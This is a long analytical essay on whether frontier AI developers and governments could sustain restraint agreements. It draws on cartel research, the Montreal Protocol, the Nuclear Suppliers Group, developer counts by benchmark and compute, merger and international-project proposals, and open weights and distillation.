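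### Membership and lifespan

*An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies* (Hay and Kelley, 1974) covers 65 American cases from 1963 to 1972. The median cartel had seven members, and 79% had fewer than ten. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. These had five members on average and lasted about six years. The true average number of members is probably higher, because when a trade association ran a cartel, prosecutors often charged only the association, and Levenstein and Suslow could not count the companies behind it.

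Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty since 1990. The cartels averaged 7.4 members and lasted 8.1 years on average. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of the number of members on the risk of collapse. Their best estimate, leaving aside cartels that the authorities broke up on their own initiative, is that each extra member lowers the yearly risk by 6%, with a margin of error from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. At the upper end, five extra members would raise the risk by about a third, so the data do not rule out a meaningful effect. They also looked for a threshold at around five members, as in Selten's model, and found none.

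Older studies give mixed results on how the number of members affects a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow's survey of earlier research, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), cites Richard Posner's finding that 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Posner had only 28 larger cartels, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The share of the market that members control predicts how long a cartel lasts more consistently than the number of members does. Three studies in the survey found that cartels lasted longer when their members had more of the market. If the same holds for AI, ten developers with 95% of the world's capacity might keep an agreement longer than three with 60%.

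How long cartels last varies widely from case to case. Three or four railroads in the American Midwest formed cartels that lasted less than two years on average, while four South African cement producers kept one going for 40 years. Swedish brewers, whose cartels had between 23 and 193 participants, maintained one for 50 years.

### The agreements that nobody recorded

Prosecutors selected most of these cases. A large cartel has more people who might talk and leaves more documents, so it may be more likely to appear in the records. A cartel that falls apart within weeks may leave no trace, which makes the average lifespan look too long. Other samples come from countries where cartels were legal, but those cartels sometimes had official help. According to Levenstein and Suslow, Japanese export cartels, which the government actively supported, lasted ten years on average, almost twice as long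 as cartels the US government prosecuted between 1955 and 1997.

Very small groups may be missing from the record because they need no explicit agreement. Two companies that watch each other closely may keep prices high without discussing them, as some pairs did in the experiments. The economist George Symeonidis compared 151 British industries and found that cartels were most common at intermediate levels of concentration. This fits the idea that companies in highly concentrated industries can keep prices high without a formal agreement. But companies in these industries also tend to differ greatly in size, which may make it harder for them to agree.

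An industry may also have many companies because it had a cartel, as high cartel prices keep weak companies in business.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the cartel studies leave out negotiations that failed. Suppose 100 groups of three companies and 100 groups of fifteen try to form a cartel, and 60 of the small groups succeed but only five of the large ones. If all 65 cartels last equally long, a study of their lifespans will find that size makes no difference, even though the small groups were twelve times as likely to reach an agreement. The cartel studies are therefore better evidence about how the number of companies affects keeping an agreement than about how it affects reaching one.

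### Cheating and outside competition

Studies of how cartels ended give mixed support to economists' long-held view that secret cheating is the main threat to cartels. The table combines figures from the 2010 study with those from the 2006 survey, which draws on samples by Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow. It leaves out cartels that ended because of war, prosecution or other causes.

| Sample | Cartel episodes | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by new competitors or substitute products |
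|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% |
| Detailed case studies | 50 | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | Just over a third |
| International cartels since 1990 | 81 | 7%, cheating only | 9% |

Most of the older samples do not distinguish a member that secretly broke the rules from one that openly demanded a larger share. The case studies do, and cheating ended only three of their 50 episodes. Bargaining failures ended far more, and entry by outsiders was the most common cause. Many cartels survived cheating because members tolerated small violations or settled them by negotiation.

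The figures for recent cartels are low because the authorities ended most of them. Another 17 of the 81 ended when a member confessed in return for leniency, a decision that often reflected how well the cartel was doing. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to its part in a cartel for methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer affected prices much, and Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join it. Rhône-Poulenc kept quiet about a second cartel, for the chemical methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

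Producers outside a cartel can also grow quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. Growth on that scale could have defeated the cartel even if every member had kept to the agreement.

### What an organiser can do

Large cartels often had outside support. According to Connor (2011), cartels with support from a third party averaged 15.5 firms, compared with 4.7 for those with no known third party. Hay and Kelley found that trade associations took part in seven of the eight cases with more than 15 firms. This support may explain why large cartels last about as long as small ones, because large groups without an organiser seldom get far enough to be recorded.

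An organiser makes cheating easier to notice. European cartonboard makers regularly reported their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Zurich company that combined the figures and sent back the totals. The American sugar industry's association acted as a court where companies accused of cheating could defend themselves.

Some cartels also agreed in advance how to correct imbalances. In the citric acid cartel, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. A third of the 81 international cartels had such a scheme. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that these schemes reduced the yearly risk of collapse by 86%, and that help from a trade association reduced it by 78%. The risk was about four times as high in cartels whose members retaliated against cheating as in those whose members did not.

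These estimates do not prove that the schemes caused the stability. Companies that already trust each other are more likely to set up a scheme, and retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel's failure rather than its cause. But the estimates fit poorly with the grim trigger in the models of agreements, because durable cartels seem to rely more on monitoring and small corrections.

Trade associations made cartels about 2.5 times as likely to be prosecuted. An AI safety agreement would avoid that problem if it were lawful, but it would be harder to audit, because counting tonnes of cartonboard is much easier than measuring the abilities of an unreleased AI system. An organiser also has no power over a company that refuses to join.

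### Restraint that pays and restraint that costs

A cartel's members profit by restricting output. Suppose four companies each sell 100 units at a price of 10 and a unit cost of 5, so each earns 500. If all four cut output by a fifth and the price rises to 14, each earns 80 × 9, or 720. Members are better off from the first month, and they keep those profits even if the cartel later collapses. They can also try again, as copper producers did when they formed five separate cartels between 1888 and 1968.

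AI developers that pause may lose income from the first month, and a failed pause can leave them permanently behind. The cartel record therefore probably overstates how long AI developers could hold back without help. However, cartels had to operate in secret, while a safety agreement could be public and legally binding.

Two international agreements restricted dangerous products for reasons other than price. They show how governments dealt with outsiders and what the leading suppliers lost by holding back.

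### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s, roughly twenty companies made most of the world's supply. Five were American, including DuPont, which made about a quarter of the total. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996, or by 2010 in developing countries.

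The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify would not have to hold back alone. Members probably had an even larger share of production capacity, since the United States, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union all joined early and had most of the large factories. China and India, whose production was small but growing, did not join at first.

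Members of the Montreal Protocol used both penalties and payments to bring in outsiders. They banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, and restricted trade in products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out could still make the chemicals but had fewer and fewer places to sell them. In 1990 members also created a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. In the earlier example of a coalition that is stable only with four members, a penalty of more than 7 for each outsider would make joining worthwhile for everyone.

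Substitutes made it much easier for producers to accept limits on CFCs. CFCs provided only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies best placed to make the substitutes were largely those that already made CFCs. Limits on production also raised the price of the remaining supply, and the United States introduced a tax in 1990 partly to capture the extra profit. Restraint therefore gave the leading producers some of the benefits of a cartel, and they kept their lead.

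Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol even though nearly every country had joined it. In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. Air samples can reveal illegal production anywhere in the world, but detection still took several years, and AI development leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

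AI developers could adopt the Montreal Protocol's method of limiting outsiders' access to members' markets, but it would work only under certain conditions. Losing that access would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would do less to deter a government that wants AI for its own army, and it could not stop people from copying a published model across a border. Developers also have no obvious substitute to sell during a pause. If a safer kind of AI system performed nearly as well as the dangerous kind, an agreement to give up the latter would be much closer to the CFC case.

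### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven exporters met in London the following year to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. They were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48.

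The founders supplied nearly all the reactors and fuel technology traded at the time. Today four companies based in member countries own almost all the world's commercial capacity to enrich uranium, a step that can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. Members mine a smaller share of the world's uranium, since Namibia and Niger are outside the group. An agreement can therefore cover nearly all of one stage of production and much less of another.

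The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted stricter rules after it grew. Its original guidelines required safeguards only on exported items, partly because France and West Germany resisted anything stricter. The group then held no full meeting until March 1991. Later that year, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that had relied partly on equipment from member countries. In 1992, with more than twenty members, the group began to require that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and it added controls on equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Shared alarm over Iraq seems to have affected the rules more than the number of members did.

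The group decides by consensus, however, so any member can block a change. Members also interpret the rules to suit themselves. China, which joined in 2004, has since built more reactors in Pakistan, even though Pakistan does not accept full inspections. China maintains that an earlier contract covers the new reactors.

The most damaging outside supplier was the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. From the late 1980s until 2003, the network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using parts from companies in several countries, including members of the group. This one network was enough to undermine the agreement, and it got much of its capability from member countries.

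Supplier controls suit the chips that AI developers need better than the models they produce, because authorities can intercept physical goods in transit. In 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. Inspecting cargo can't stop someone from sending a model over the internet.

The group also asks for a different kind of restraint from a pause. Its members give up some export sales but remain free to improve their own reactors, and those with nuclear weapons keep them. Limiting what others can buy may even preserve the members' lead. An agreement among AI developers not to publish the weights of their most dangerous models would work similarly. An agreement to stop building such models would require the leading developers to give up part of their lead over any outsider that continued, which neither the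 Nuclear Suppliers Group nor the Montreal Protocol demanded of leading suppliers.

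## How many frontier developers there are, including national projects

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could start with seven members because those seven supplied nearly all the nuclear technology that mattered. An agreement among AI developers would need to identify a similar group, which in autumn 2026 consisted of either two or seven developers, depending on the criterion. Many governments also fund AI projects, but few of those projects come close to the leading developers, which complicates the count.

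### Counting by test scores

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines the results of several hard tests into one score for each AI model. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists six developers with a model above 50 on July 17, up from two in early June. Anthropic scored 60, OpenAI 59, the Chinese company Moonshot AI 57 and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 54. Meta and another Chinese company, Z.ai, each scored 51.

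A fixed threshold of 50 exaggerates the change because scores keep rising. In July, three developers were within three points of the top score, four were within six, and all six were within nine. The leader's margin over the next-best model did shrink, however, from four points in June to one.

By September, fewer developers were close to the top. Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder and gave Anthropic and OpenAI 53 each and Meta 48, so only two developers were within three points of the lead. Google, which was not among July's six, ranked seventh on September 4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*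 that Anthropic's model leads only at its highest setting, and that at a lower one the leading models tie at 62.

The leading developers advance so quickly that one that pauses can soon drop out of the count. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* scores the OpenAI model that shared the lead in September at 57 on the newer version of the index, eight points below Claude Fable 5.2. If OpenAI had paused after releasing that model, within three months it would have failed a test that counts only developers within five points of the leader, and the pause would have reduced the count by one. A falling count is therefore poor evidence that the pressure against restraint has eased.

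### Counting by time and by computing power

A rule based on time is easier to interpret. A developer is within six months of the frontier if its best model is at least as good as the best model anyone had six months ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about seven points every six months. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the top score at 174 in November 2026, so a developer would need about 167 to be within six months of the frontier.

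The index is too imprecise to distinguish developers that are only weeks apart. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, equal to about four months of progress. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the tests. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights, so they may be further behind than their scores suggest.

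Results from Artificial Analysis suggest that by late November, roughly six developers had released a model better than any available six months earlier. On the version of the index used in July, no model scored above 56 before June 9. Moonshot then scored 57. In September, Meta's newest model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 59 in July, and SpaceXAI ranked above Moonshot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all led the index since then. Z.ai ranked just below Moonshot in September and is probably a seventh. The tests changed between versions of the index, so the count could be off by one or two.

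Counting developers by computing power gives a different list. At the end of 2025, companies expected five American data centres to reach about a gigawatt each during 2026. Amazon was building one for Anthropic, Oracle was to run another for OpenAI, and Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI were each building their own. Counting only the owners of these sites leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that led the index in September. Counting only developers with a single site of that size can also miss Google, which trains its models across several data centres at once.

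| Rule | Developers that meet it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 points of the top Intelligence Index score, July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot | 3 |
| The same, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| The same, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, probably Google | 2 or 3 |
| Within six months of the best model, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, probably Z.ai | 6 or 7 |
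| Main user of one of the five gigawatt sites planned for 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | 5 |
| Owner of one of those sites as well as a developer | Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | 3 |

The right count depends on the mechanism. For the penalty, the narrow counts are probably best, because customers who leave a developer want something about as good. In July they could find it easily, since OpenAI's best model scored one point less than Anthropic's and cost $1.04 per test task, against $2.75 for Anthropic's. For replacement, the six-month count is better, because any of those six or seven developers could soon build much the same system as a paused rival.

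All of these rules miss systems that developers keep secret, so they would not count a military project with no public model. Artificial Analysis describes its index as mainly a test of English text, with knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities each making up a quarter of the weight.

Globaia counts 12 changes of leading developer on Epoch's index since March 2023, or about one every four months. Google went from seventh place to first in about two months. A developer that falls behind on quality can therefore sometimes recover, which weakens one argument that competition selects against restraint. But Google could pay for its recovery with money from its advertising business. A company that depends on investors might lose its funding while in seventh place.

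Revenue would be a better basis for an effective number than test scores, but companies do not report it in comparable ways. Google and Meta do not report income from their models separately, and a sale through a cloud company can appear in two companies' accounts. Hypothetical revenue shares for seven developers suggest a likely range of about three to five. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had 40% of revenue and the other five shared the rest equally, the effective number would be about 3.0. If the two leaders had 30% each, it would be about 4.7.

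### The suppliers they share

Rival developers rely on the same few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. Google and Amazon design their own, but TSMC makes most of those too.

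| Stage | Main suppliers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 1 |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% | About 1.2 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At most 3 |

China is a partial exception. Export controls stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines there, so Chinese factories make AI chips with older ones. These chips are weaker and scarcer, but no foreign supplier can withhold them.

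A few suppliers could in principle enforce an agreement that the developers could not enforce themselves. If a developer broke a pause, TSMC could stop making its chips. This would work slowly, because the developer would keep the chips it already had. If ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines to TSMC, the effect would take longer still, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already had. Suppliers also lose sales when developers hold back, so they have little reason to enforce a pause unless a government makes them.

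Shared supply can also put a developer that pauses at a greater disadvantage. When factories are working at full capacity, the chips that one developer does not buy go to another. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and a cloud company has an incentive to offer the machines to someone else when a tenant stops training. During Alder's three-month pause, its closest rival might use the idle machines for extra research. An agreement to pause would therefore have to cover the freed computing power as well as the developers' own actions.

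Ownership ties also make it harder to count independent developers. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, as has Amazon. An investor in two rivals has less to gain from a race between them, but it may want both to grow quickly.

### What national projects have built

Many governments now describe AI as something they must be able to produce at home. Their programmes differ greatly in size, and most fund computing power, skills or models for local languages. The amounts below are official commitments as announced, and some are targets for private investment that may never be met.

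| Government | Commitment | Models |
|---|---|---|
| China | A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in 2025 | Companies build the leading models |
| European Union | A €20 billion fund, announced in 2025, for up to five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each | OpenEuroLLM, a €37 million project, trains new models for European languages |
| South Korea | Computing power and data for five teams chosen in August 2025 | New models, with a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones |
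| Japan | Subsidised computing for model developers since 2024, under a programme called GENIAC | Some new models, some adaptations of foreign ones |
| India | 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years from 2024, and about 38,000 chips by 2025 | New models, mainly for Indian languages |
| United Arab Emirates | A one-gigawatt data centre planned with OpenAI and other American companies | The Falcon series, trained from scratch, and K2 Think, adapted from a Chinese model |
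| Saudi Arabia | Humain, an AI company that the state's investment fund launched in 2025 | Arabic models, some of them adapted from Meta's Llama 2 |

None of these government projects had put its own model near the frontier by September 2026. The seven leading developers in that month's ranking were all companies, five American and two Chinese. Smaller budgets help explain this. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for AI, and India's five-year budget would have covered less than five days of that.

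China is the hardest case to classify. Moonshot and Z.ai are companies with private investors, but the Chinese government can direct them in ways that no Western government directs OpenAI. For a safety agreement, China might therefore count as one party instead of two or more. If the United States is also counted as one party, the developers within six months of the frontier would answer to two governments.

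A project that trains its own models is a different kind of rival from one that adapts someone else's. K2 Think started from Qwen 2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. If Alibaba stopped publishing, the project would need another model to start from. Training from scratch is slower and usually gives a worse result for the same money, but it leaves a country with engineers who can build models without relying on another developer's. In January 2026, South Korea's government removed Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its competition because Naver's model included a component with weights from Qwen.

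A third possibility is that a government adds computing power without adding a developer, as with the Emirati data centre. OpenAI is one of the partners and can use part of the site. Such a project may strengthen an existing frontier developer more than any local one.

For now, national projects therefore add few capable rivals. They may have more effect on how long rivals last. A private company that trails by two years may run out of money, but a government can keep paying for a weak developer because it values independence. If the leaders agreed to stop for three years, a subsidised follower that carried on could catch up. The same money could keep a restrained developer running, since a public project does not need customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about cautious public projects depends on their not needing customers, but most of the governments in the table justify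 their projects by the need to catch up, which gives them little reason to be cautious.

### Why selection acts differently on states

Selection among companies works partly by driving some out of business, but states almost never fail in this way. A country that falls behind in AI keeps its territory and its power to tax, and the number of states barely changes over a decade. Governments also change policy after an election or a change of leader, so a state's caution in one period doesn't reliably predict its caution in the next. Selection against restrained states, in the literal sense of eliminating them, should therefore be slow.

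Fear that a rival will gain a military advantage can lead a government to give up restraint long before any such advantage exists. Bostrom described this anticipation, which can arise with only one rival.

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, reach quite different conclusions about how much a state has to fear from falling behind in AI. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. An attacker could not rehearse the strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network. Fearon also argues that even a country with a far larger economy and better conventional forces would not dare to invade a nuclear power.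 If he is right, a nuclear-armed state can survive falling behind in AI.

Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong, so survival is not the test. A rough calculation shows that even a small expected benefit could persuade them to race. Suppose a government rates the harm from racing at 5 and the harm from losing its nuclear deterrent at 1,000. Racing then looks worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. No intelligence service can estimate the chance that precisely, so a government that fears the worst can always find a reason to race. States without nuclear weapons don't have even the reassurance that Fearon offers.

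States can also attack their rivals, which companies can't lawfully do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Mueller considers how a country could avert attacks on its AI projects by hardening or hiding its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive with offers such as transparency or shared technology. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent against sabotage or cyberattacks, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

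The prospect of attack could favour restraint, since a country that races ahead becomes a target, but it could equally push a leader to finish before anyone can stop it. Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities is the greatest danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The models of races with hidden and visible capabilities partly support both views, because openness helps when rivals turn out to be far apart and hurts when they are close.

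Shared danger gives states a motive to cooperate that does not depend on trust. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation to a game between countries, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Whether they do in practice depends on governments taking the danger as seriously as the advantage they expect from AI.

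### Merging the Western projects

If competition makes developers careless, one remedy is to have fewer of them. The United States could merge its leading projects, and perhaps those of its allies, into one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

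The clearest benefit of a single project is that no Western developer would have to worry that another would release first. Hadshar and Davidson expect the gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project could still race each other and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Merging would also remove some useful rivalry. Competitors look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. They may also sell safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

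Merging Western AI projects could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling their computing power should speed up their work and lengthen the lead, which would let the merged project pause for longer without falling behind. If the lead were six months and pooling added three, the project could pause for almost nine months at the most dangerous stage. But if China responded by merging its own projects and gained five months, the lead would shrink to four, leaving the West less time to pause than before the merger.

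Other effects may cancel the gain from pooling. A large government project could be slow and less inventive. China might try harder to steal the project's models, or try to delay the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically awkward to announce a pause in the project just before it finished.

The race models suggest another reason for doubt. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the number of teams does not reduce risk if their enmity doubles. If three moderately hostile American developers merged, the remaining American and Chinese projects might be intensely hostile to each other. Gan's main calculation is more favourable to merging, but even there risk falls most when the last rival disappears.

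Cost may reduce the number of projects without any decision to merge them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a second project can pay its way if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. In general, if N equal projects each pay a cost C and share a revenue R, they break even when

R/N ≥ C, so N ≤ R/C.

If total revenue is $90 billion and each developer's costs are $20 billion, the market can support four developers. If costs then quadruple while revenue only doubles, it can support two. The true limit is probably lower, because price competition would reduce total revenue as developers joined. But governments and patient investors can keep more projects going than this calculation allows, and antitrust law makes it harder to go from two projects to one.

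### The danger of a single project

The main objection to merging is that it would give a few people too much power. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and would be close to the government. The experts best able to expose its wrongdoing would no longer work for a competitor. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control, for instance by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to its leaders.

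Careful design could reduce the danger. Several companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But whoever controlled the project might later drop these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whatever its policy.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, although they stress how uncertain this is. Their conclusion rests partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in return for a slower race. The conclusion also depends on regulation being able to control a race among several Western companies. If it couldn't, the case for merging would be stronger.

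Some proposals fall between one project and many. In one, a central project would do only the first, most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and then share its models with private companies. In another, private projects would continue but would need a central body's permission to train a much more capable system. This would remove part of the penalty for restraint, since no rival could leap ahead during a pause without permission, and several independent companies would remain. A third proposal would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. This would limit the leader's power but keep more rivals close behind.

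### An international project

Merging several countries' projects would answer part of the objection, because no single government would have complete control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Others, including China, could join later. Taiwan could invest but would not be a founder.

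Members would agree to get the project's approval before training any model outside it with more than 10^27 computing operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with members. This combination of payments and trade restrictions resembles the Montreal Protocol's treatment of outsiders.

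The case for such a monopoly is that, with no competitor close behind, the project would have time to stop for a few months whenever its systems began to improve too fast to understand. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses, and would have fewer places where it had to protect its models. These advantages depend on the ban, because the project would face a rival again if a capable country ignored the ban and could make its own chips.

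Under the plan, the United States could decide most questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority and it would have 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, 10% would be reserved for countries that respect the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just enough to act without anyone else. Any four founders could block a major decision, including a decision to deploy a model. Pausing a model's training is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide that alone.

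Under the plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse this. A milder version would let each founding country own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the United States could feasibly accept these limits because the plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions. The United States would also share the cost with them and secure its supply of chips. The suppliers have some leverage too, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Such threats seem far-fetched today, but a government might make them if it expected to lose all influence over the most powerful technology in the world.

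The plan's author has become less confident in it. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will produce safe systems, and that AI research done by AI will speed up progress less dramatically than he once feared. If either is true, there is less reason to accept the bureaucracy and concentrated power that a single project would bring.

### Rules for telling military AI apart

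Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a more limited form of cooperation in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that ordinary arms control does not suit AI, because the same system can serve a hospital or an army. Inspectors can tell a reactor from a warhead, but to check how a country uses its AI they would have to see its military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow.

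Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Unlike a price-fixing cartel, it would not limit output, nor would it require anyone to pause. Companies would join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards, help with the cost of meeting them, and shut out companies that refused.

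The proposal takes advantage of the small number of developers. A handful of companies and governments can set a standard that everyone else must follow to sell in the main markets, so a universal treaty is unnecessary. The proposal also requires less of its members than a pause would, because each can keep improving its systems. In this respect it resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Standards for marking military AI systems would do little directly for a developer in Alder's position, whose customers would leave just as quickly if it switched off a civilian system. But a state that could see which of its rival's systems were military would have less reason to treat every civilian advance as a threat, and so less reason to press its own companies to keep going. However, a government that wanted to hide its strength could run an unmarked civilian model for its army, and the standards would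 then give its rivals false reassurance.

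## How open weights and distillation add rivals

K2 Think, an Emirati model, was built from a Chinese model that anyone could download, which spared its developers the most expensive part of the work. Companies that cannot afford to build a frontier model can also follow the leaders more cheaply by starting from published weights, training on a stronger model's answers, or waiting until the same result costs less. How much these methods matter if the leaders stop depends on whether followers can keep advancing on their own.

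### Running a published model

To build a model from scratch, a company has to hire researchers, collect data, run many experiments and pay for a long training run. With open weights, it can instead download the model's parameters, load them onto chips it owns or rents, and start answering requests. It can also train the model further on its own data for a small fraction of the original cost.

Open models are often cheap to use as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested several models on a simulated attack against a company's network. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a long run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models from Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

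Nobody can recall published weights. A developer that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. People who have their own copies can remove the safeguards, pass the files on and run the model privately. If Alder had published the weights of its suspect system, switching off its own servers would have stopped only some of the copies.

Open weights add far more sellers than developers. Thousands of companies could offer GLM-5.2, but it would be the same model, and most of them could not train its successor. An agreement to stop building more capable models would therefore need the consent of the few companies that train open models, not of everyone who runs them. An agreement to withhold a dangerous model would have to be in place before any of those companies published it.

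### Training on a stronger model's answers

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, often many variations on one kind of task, such as programming. The developer keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as feedback for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

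Distillation can require only a modest amount of data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so DeepSeek combined distillation with published weights.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA Diamond) |
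|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but scored nearly a third lower than R1 in science. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore save much more computing than one that wants the original's full range of abilities. For broad ability, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

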